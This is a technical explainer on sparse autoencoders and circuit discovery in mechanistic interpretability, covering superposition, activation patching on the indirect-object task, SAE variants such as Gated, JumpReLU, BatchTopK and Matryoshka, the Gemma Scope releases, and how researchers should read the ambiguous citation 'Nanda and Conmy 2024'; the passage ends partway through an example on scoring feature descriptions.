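# Sparse autoencoder features in mechanistic interpretability, and the circuit-discovery work of Conmy and Nanda

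## Neurons, features and circuits, and what "Nanda and Conmy 2024" refers to

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers choose the training procedure but don't specify what the network will learn, so a finished language model comes with no description of how it works. Researchers look for *features*, which are roughly the concepts a network represents internally, and *circuits*, which are the connected pieces of computation behind a particular behaviour. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the internals of the first. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who have published together as members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, have worked on both features and circuits,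 which is partly why it is hard to tell which work "Nanda and Conmy 2024" refers to.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. A stack of layers then adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

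$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This makes the model easier to analyze, because a researcher can examine what each term in the sum contributed.

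$\mathrm{Attn}$ is a set of attention heads that run in parallel. A head carries information between token positions. At each position, it computes a weight for every position it can attend to, then adds a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and projects the result back down. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers in the larger space are the *neurons*. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test subject, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

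An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position while it processes a text. Activations differ with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a concept, and in image models some neurons do seem to represent one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves of one orientation, and a neuron that detects dog heads from any angle. It also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether this neuron was detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, the researchers looked at images optimised to make it fire. These showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with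 nothing in common between them.

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and the weight alone isn't enough to separate them.

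The best-known explanation is the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains the geometry. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent many more concepts if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, since an active concept makes every overlapping concept look slightly active too. This does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping concepts then seldom appear together. A nonlinear function such as ReLU can also filter out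 small amounts of interference.

The simplest case, in which two concepts are stored in a single number, shows why the nonlinearity matters. One concept pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. If only one is present, ReLU recovers it. The positive part of the number gives the first concept, and the positive part after flipping the sign gives the second. The method fails only when both are present and partly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the concepts become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

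Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to represent five synthetic features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

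These networks were tiny and their data artificial, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis either. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network could have exactly as many features as dimensions, all at right angles to one another but rotated so that none lines up with a neuron. Every neuron would then respond to a mixture of features without any superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Whether or not superposition explains polysemantic neurons, a single neuron is a poor unit of analysis, and a direction that runs across many neurons may be a better one.

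### Features and circuits

"Feature" is hard to define. Olah and colleagues used it to mean a direction in the space of a layer's activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons. Elhage and colleagues considered several ways to define which directions count as features and found problems with all of them. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature, which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes properties that a model has discovered but people have not, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition was slightly circular.

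Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept *and* has a causal role in how the model expresses it. The causal requirement makes their definition stricter, because a direction could be strongly active on every mention of weddings and still have no influence on what the model writes next.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without a list of concepts to look for. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. An *SAE feature* is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. Features are the candidate parts of an explanation, and circuits are the connections between the parts. Features are only candidates because the model may not use them, and much of the argument over SAEs is about how often it does.

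A *circuit* is a subgraph of a model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are parts of the model, and its edges are the routes by which one part affects another. Researchers choose which parts to use as nodes. Olah and colleagues used features, connected by weights, and traced how InceptionV1 builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. Later work on language models often used whole attention heads and MLP layers instead. The architecture already defines these components, so researchers don't have to find them first. But a head may have several functions, so identifying it as part of a circuit doesn't show what it contributes.

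### Activation patching and the indirect object task

The standard test case for circuits in language models is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and explained how GPT-2 small performs it. The task is simple to study because the right answer is a single token and researchers can generate any number of prompts by swapping names, places and objects in a template.

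Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's scores for the two names before it converts them into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the average gap was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The difference is probably due to scoring, since it is easier to beat one other name than every other word in the vocabulary. On average, GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of 49%.

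To find out which components matter, researchers use *activation patching*. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it, one overwrites some of a model's activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observes how the output changes. The same technique also goes by the names causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs:

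1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position put in the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that one activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. A researcher can repeat the third run for every layer and position to map where the information is.

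For IOI, the second input can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", so that no name is the obvious answer. The researcher takes one head's output from this run, puts it into the run on the original sentence and measures how far the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues refined this method into *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They first patched each head's direct route to the final prediction, and only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) made the logit difference drop sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise, so those two heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right name.

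Wang and colleagues then traced which earlier heads affected the ones they had already found, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. In outline, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to turn the attention of the last group, the *name mover heads*, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. In a separate test of copying, Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights of the three main name movers. The same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

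The study also found that GPT-2 small contains *backup* name movers, which take over the copying only when the regular ones are disabled. A small change after an intervention therefore does not show that the component was inactive, since another may have taken over. The results also depend on the value used to replace a component's output. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, and they used its average over many prompts when they removed heads altogether. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred activations from another real prompt, arguing that zeros and averages can put a model into states it would never reach by itself.

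### Which work the citation means

All this patching takes a lot of work, and the 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues introduced an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), that automates the search for the connections that matter. In a discussion of automated circuit discovery, "Nanda and Conmy 2024" most likely means this paper, with the names and year slightly wrong. Arthur Conmy wrote it with Augustine Mavor-Parker, Aengus Lynch, Stefan Heimersheim and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, not with Nanda. The year is 2024 because the paper appeared in volume 36 of the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and some reference lists date that volume 2024. O'Neill and Bui (2024) do so in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, and cite ACDC as "Conmy et al., 2024" throughout.

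But "Conmy & Nanda, 2024" also exists as a citation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) use it in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, in a sentence about the practical benefits that SAE research might bring. Their reference list gives the title as "Activation steering with SAEs", which is a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and part of a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In the post, Conmy and Nanda use SAE features to change what a language model writes, but do not search for circuits.

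The closest the two came to this subject in 2024 was a series of four posts with Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, which Conmy (2024) collected in *Attention Output SAEs*. The four researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and used them to examine the IOI circuit. This was circuit analysis, but Wang and colleagues had already found the circuit by hand. Still, the two names are understandably linked. Nanda proposed attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, in 2022, and a year later Conmy co-wrote a paper that applied it to circuit discovery.

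There is no known 2024 paper by Nanda and Conmy on automated circuit discovery, so readers have to interpret the citation from context. It is best read as the 2023 ACDC paper when it appears alongside algorithms that search for circuits, and as the Alignment Forum post when it appears alongside steering or SAE features.

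## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

The SAE features in Conmy and Nanda's post come from a network with a single hidden layer, far simpler than the language model whose activations it takes as input. Its first half, the *encoder*, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Its second half, the *decoder*, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. The sum should be close to the original activation. Researchers train the two halves together on activations from a large body of text and leave the language model unchanged.

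### The equations

Suppose an activation $x$ has $n$ numbers and the dictionary has $M$ features. The SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the $M$ strengths. To get the strength of feature $i$, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, $d_i$, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is an offset that stays the same for every input. Every activation then splits into a part that the SAE accounts for and a part that it doesn't:

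$$x = \hat{x} + e = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i + e$$

The reconstruction error $e$ is the difference between the activation $x$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so $x = \hat{x} + e$ holds however bad the SAE is. An explanation that mentions only features explains $\hat{x}$ and omits $e$.

$M$ is usually much larger than $n$, to make room for concepts in superposition. But a large dictionary makes good reconstruction too easy. With $2n$ features, an SAE could copy every activation perfectly by giving each of the $n$ numbers one feature for its positive values and another for its negative values. It would have learned nothing about the model. The training loss therefore also has to reward using few features at a time. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version, which they take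 from earlier work at Anthropic:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, penalizes the total strength of the active features, and researchers choose $\lambda$ to set its weight. Penalizing the *number* of active features would be closer to the goal, but that number doesn't change when a strength goes from 1.9 to 1.8, so it would give gradient descent a gradient of zero.

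An SAE could also lower its L1 penalty without changing its output, by dividing all its strengths by ten and making its directions ten times longer. The usual fix is to hold every direction at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, which also stops rescaling from lowering the penalty.

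This loss does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be understandable, but they have to examine the features after training to find out.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what the encoder can and can't do. Three feature directions of length 1 lie in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, so any two overlap, with a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, and all biases are zero.

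If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is $2d_1$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0. These are the correct feature strengths, so the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

Suppose the first two features are both active at strength 2, so the activation is $2d_1 + 2d_2$. The first reading is 1, the sum of 2 from its own feature and −1 from its overlap with the second. The second reading is also 1, and the third is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder therefore produces $d_1 + d_2$, which is half of the original activation. If all three features are active at strength 2, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so the autoencoder cannot recover any of them.

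More training wouldn't help, because no choice of weights and biases recovers the right strengths for every feature alone and every pair. Doubling the encoder's weights, for example, would correct the readings when two features are active but give a reading of 4 when only one is. The method therefore depends on features being sparse, even in a language model, where directions can overlap much less than in this example.

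### Dictionary size, L0, loss recovered and dead features

Researchers choose the dictionary size, $M$, before training. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) tried sizes from 3,072 to 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, or 4 to 32 times the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. Templeton and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

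L0 is the average number of features active on one token. It was below 300 in all three of the Claude dictionaries, so on a typical token fewer than one in 100,000 of the largest dictionary's features was active. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

Variance treats all parts of an activation alike, though, and the language model may depend heavily on some parts and hardly at all on others. *Loss recovered* measures the damage to the model directly. A researcher runs the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and records how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. If $L$ is the model's average prediction loss, then

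$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

This score can be very misleading, because it depends on how much damage the zeros do. The appendix to the 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues contains a good example, from two SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google:

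| Activation in layer 13 | L0 | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 31.8 | 2.543 | 2.648 | 30.359 | 99.6% |
| MLP output | 36.0 | 2.543 | 2.553 | 2.588 | 76.4% |

The residual-stream SAE raises the model's loss about ten times as much as the MLP one does, yet it gets a far better score. Its score is measured against wiping out the residual stream, which destroys the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran into the same problem at OpenAI. Their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider the compute figure the more natural measure.

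Gao and colleagues also point out that a better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction isn't always an improvement. An infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation would be useless, even though it would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token.

A *dead feature* is one that almost never activates. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest Claude dictionary, 2% of features were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, where only about 12 million of the 34 million features were not dead. Senthooran Rajamanoharan explains the cause in the same progress update as Conmy and Nanda's post. The L1 penalty pushes a feature's strength down whenever it is active. Once the feature stops activating, ReLU outputs a constant zero, so training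 gets no signal about how to bring it back.

Several methods reduce the number of dead features. *Resampling* periodically gives dead features new weights, aimed at activations that the live features reconstruct badly. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a second loss term that trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error. In their tests, up to 90% of features died without such measures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE trained with them.

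### Shrinkage, and the Gated and JumpReLU remedies

The L1 penalty has another side effect, which is easiest to see with a single feature. If the feature's true strength is $a$, the SAE does best by choosing the $z$ that minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, this gives 1.8. The loss there is $0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76$, compared with 0.80 at the correct value of 2, so training pushes the feature's strength below its correct value. Researchers call this *shrinkage*. It reduces every active feature by the same $\lambda/2$, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their strength, and those below 0.2 disappear. Reducing the stronger features doesn't make the description sparser, since a feature at 1.8 counts towards L0 just as much as a feature at 2.

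Both Conmy and Nanda are among the authors of the *Gated SAE*, the remedy that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed in April 2024. The ordinary encoder has two jobs, to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are, and only detection needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE separates them:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

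The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 for features that count as present and 0 for the rest. The second gives each feature's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two feature by feature. The L1 penalty applies only to the readings that set the gate. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient for training, so the researchers added another training task, in which the gate's readings must reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps the penalty from distorting the dictionary through this task.

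On the layer 16 attention outputs of Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 20.8 recovered 72% of the loss, and its reconstructions were about 81% of the right size. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 17.2 and a dictionary one-sixth as large recovered 80% of the loss, and its reconstructions were 99% of the right size. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs needed half the L0 of baseline SAEs to recover the same loss.

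Correcting the feature strengths accounts for the smaller part of the Gated SAE's improvement over the baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by freezing a baseline SAE's directions and training only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the baseline to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

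The *JumpReLU SAE* achieves the same separation more simply. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), again including Conmy and Nanda, kept the ordinary encoder but gave each feature a threshold $\theta$, learned during training. A reading at or below $\theta$ becomes zero, and a reading above it passes through unchanged. Suppose a feature's reading is 2 when it is present and up to 0.5, from interference, when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU can remove the interference only with a bias of −0.5, which also reduces the 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the interference and keeps the 2.

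The penalty is now $\lambda$ times the number of active features, instead of $\lambda$ times their total strength. In the one-feature case with $\lambda = 0.4$, keeping a feature of strength 2 adds a penalty of 0.4, while dropping it would add $2^2 = 4$ in reconstruction error. The SAE keeps the feature at full strength. It drops only features weaker than $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, because the penalty for keeping them would exceed the error from dropping them.

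The thresholds are hard to train directly because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on a given input. It does affect the average over many inputs, because a few feature values always lie close enough to the threshold to cross it. The researchers estimate this effect from the values within a narrow window around $\theta$. If keeping those values reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ on average, the threshold goes down; otherwise it goes up.

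On Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs, the main alternative. But they had more features that are active on over 10% of tokens, and such features tend to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

### Setting the number of active features directly

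With a sparsity penalty, researchers have to guess a value of $\lambda$, train the SAE and see what L0 they get. The *TopK SAE* of Gao and colleagues keeps the $k$ largest readings for each token and sets the others to zero, so researchers choose L0 directly by setting $k$. It has no sparsity penalty, and therefore no shrinkage. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a replication in which TopK and Gated SAEs performed about equally well, and both clearly beat standard SAEs on L0 and reconstruction error.

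TopK's weakness is that it keeps the same number of features for every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda relaxed this with *BatchTopK*, which fixes only the average number per token across a batch. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with readings of 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 for the first and 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 3 and 0.2 from the second, so it discards a strong feature (the first token's 3) and keeps a negligible one (the second token's 0.2). BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings in the batch, three from the first token and one from the second.

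During training, BatchTopK makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in its batch. To remove this dependency after training, it switches to a single fixed threshold, which makes it a kind of JumpReLU. The SAEs activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with the fewest on the marker that opens each text, where there is little to describe.

BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level but preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest setting, $k = 16$. The better reconstruction therefore often lost more of the information the model needed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a reason not to rank the methods by reconstruction alone.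 They also list newer rules for allocating active features, including AdaptiveK, which sets their number according to the input's estimated complexity.

### Nested dictionaries

All these variants change how many features are active and how strong they are, but SAE training still rewards covering as much as possible with each active feature. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for female names and another for "Lily". On the token "Lily", the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the female-name direction into the "Lily" feature and switching the general feature off. The general feature then fails to activate on a female name, a problem known as *feature absorption*. Larger dictionaries create more opportunities for it.

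Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper that Nanda co-wrote, address this with dictionaries that fit inside one another like Russian dolls. They choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$ and require the first $m_1$ features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all the errors:

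$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The training loss also includes a small term against dead features, and the version for Gemma 2 2B uses BatchTopK to enforce sparsity. If the female-name feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "Lily" feature appears only in a larger one, switching off the general feature on "Lily" no longer lowers the total loss, because the smallest dictionary has no "Lily" feature to use instead and its error would go up.

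Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data generated from a known tree of features, in which a "child" feature could appear only together with its "parent". In the standard SAE, the parent feature turned off whenever one of its children was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent feature stayed on, and the learned directions nearly matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the nested dictionaries also had much less absorption than standard ones, but slightly worse reconstruction, the measure on which most of the earlier variants competed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a second training run may still not find the same features, so they aren't fully dependable.

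### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

An SAE may reconstruct an activation badly because its dictionary lacks the right directions or because its encoder computes the wrong strengths, as it did with two active features in the plane. Lewis Smith, a co-author of the Gated SAE paper, separated these two causes in an experiment published in 2024 in the same progress update as Conmy and Nanda's post. Smith kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with an optimisation algorithm that found the strengths afresh for each activation.

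The algorithm, *gradient pursuit*, builds up a description one feature at a time:

1. Find the direction in the dictionary that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained.
2. Add that feature to the active set.
3. Adjust the strengths of all the active features to reduce the remaining error, and set any negative strength to zero.
4. Repeat until the number of steps reaches the target L0.

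In the plane with two features active at strength 2, a method that fully refits the strengths at each step picks the features one at a time and finds strengths of 2 and 2, whereas the encoder found 1 and 1. Gradient pursuit approximates the refit at each step, because an exact refit is slow on the chips that run language models.

Smith applied this to dictionaries trained on a one-layer model with different L1 penalties. As expected, the optimiser recovered more of the loss than the original encoders did at the same L0. Surprisingly, the best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. Even when the optimiser could use far fewer features, this dictionary beat those trained to be that sparse. Smith saw similar results in larger models. A simpler check, which kept the encoder but used only its largest activations, gave a similar result. With 20 active features, a dictionary trained with about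 100 did better than one trained with 20.

If this holds up, the best sparsity for learning a dictionary differs from the best sparsity for reading one, and researchers could train at a high L0 and trim the features afterwards. A weaker L1 penalty may simply distort the directions less. That would fit the follow-up in the Gated SAE paper, where the best Gated dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20, was roughly as good as the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99.

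But L0 may exaggerate the difference. Baseline encoders produce many tiny activations that count toward L0 but contribute almost nothing, so an SAE with an L0 of 99 may effectively use far fewer features. A higher L0 can also hurt feature recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data in which TopK's recovery of the true features fell from 98% to 23% as $k$ rose from 20 to 50.

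One reason to keep the weak encoder is that a language model has to read its own features with fairly simple operations and probably can't run a step-by-step search to find them. The model may therefore not use features that only such a search can detect. Smith found that the optimiser and the encoder largely agreed on a feature's strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Smith couldn't tell whether the weak ones were noise, and did not recommend replacing the encoder with the optimiser. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) later built matching pursuit, a related algorithm, into the SAE itself.

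### Dictionaries that anyone can use

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is too expensive for most groups outside large companies. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has therefore released two large collections, and Conmy and Nanda co-authored both. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most were trained on the base models, with an additional set for the version of the 9-billion-parameter model that follows instructions.

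*Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), is the successor to Gemma Scope and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An online demo (Google DeepMind, 2025) accompanied its release in December 2025. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers spread across each model's depth have more SAEs to choose from, with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150 and up to a million features for the residual stream. The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, and versions of all of these for the chat models.

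Its SAEs use JumpReLU with nested Matryoshka dictionaries, and the sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target L0. Researchers can therefore control L0 directly, which was the appeal of TopK, while the number of active features can still vary from token to token. A second penalty discourages features from being active too often, the known weakness of JumpReLU.

The company said the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Anyone can download the weights and use them under a licence that requires only attribution. For the four layers with the wider choice, McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, at a single combination of size and L0. Other researchers can use these to check how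 much the features depend on the starting point.

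## Why SAE features are judged easier to interpret than neurons, and how well that judgement holds

Researchers train SAEs because they expect the features to be easier to understand than neurons. Early tests strongly supported that expectation. Later controls showed that random networks and partly random SAEs can earn similar scores. In late 2026, several researchers also questioned whether neurons were ever as hard to interpret as the field believed.

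### The argument and what it assumes

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual version of the argument, which starts by attributing polysemantic neurons to superposition. This assumes that neurons mix concepts because the network has too few dimensions to represent each one separately, and that concepts are represented as directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways a neuron could be polysemantic without superposition. In one of them, the network represents features nonlinearly, and a dictionary of directions would be the wrong tool for finding those features.

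If concepts are directions, a larger and sparser basis may be able to separate them. Suppose "cat" and "car" are two perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE could learn these two directions or two blends of them, one halfway between "cat" and "car" and the other halfway between "cat" and the opposite of "car". If a text about a cat produces an activation of 2 in the "cat" direction, representing it takes either the "cat" feature alone at strength 2 or both blends at strength 1.41 each, for a total of 2.83. The separate features are therefore sparser in both the number of active features and their total strength.

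Now suppose the training text never mentions one without the other, so that both always have strength 2. The SAE can represent them with one blended feature at strength 2.83 or two separate features with a total strength of 4, and it does better by learning the blend. Training therefore separates things that *occur* separately. The argument also has to assume that the model computes with these same things, and feature absorption is a known exception. In one example, the SAE switches off "female name" on "Lily" because this leaves one fewer feature active, whatever the model itself does.

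Finally, a sparse code gives a reader few items to inspect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why the choice of items matters. In "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", an explanation that credits the token "Socrates" could mean the name, the subject of a premise, the variable in a syllogism or just the capital letter. Features could in principle distinguish these meanings. But even a dictionary with exactly one feature per concept would be useless to a reader if thousands of features were active at once.

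So the reader has to hope that few enough features are active to examine, and that the error term contains nothing important. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the average number of features active per token (L0) was just under 300 at worst. A sentence of 20 tokens could therefore have almost 6,000 feature activations at a single layer. That is a tiny fraction of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary, but still too many for anyone to read through.

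### How researchers score a description

The oldest method of judging how interpretable a feature is has a person read the passages that activate it most strongly, describe what they have in common and rate how well the description fits. This can make a feature seem easier to interpret than it is, because the strongest examples are also the most consistent. Templeton and colleagues found that the top activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones included references to other monuments and similar bridges. Their feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

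Nobody can rate millions of features by hand, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated the work with language models. One model, the explainer, takes passages that strongly activate a neuron or feature and writes a description. Another model, the judge, uses only that description to predict the activations on new text. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

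In a made-up example with four tokens, two features share the description "the Golden Gate Bridge". One responds mainly to the bridge and slightly to something else, while the other responds equally to the bridge and to butter.

| Token | Prediction | Bridge feature | Bridge-and-butter feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| butter | 0 | 2 | 8 |
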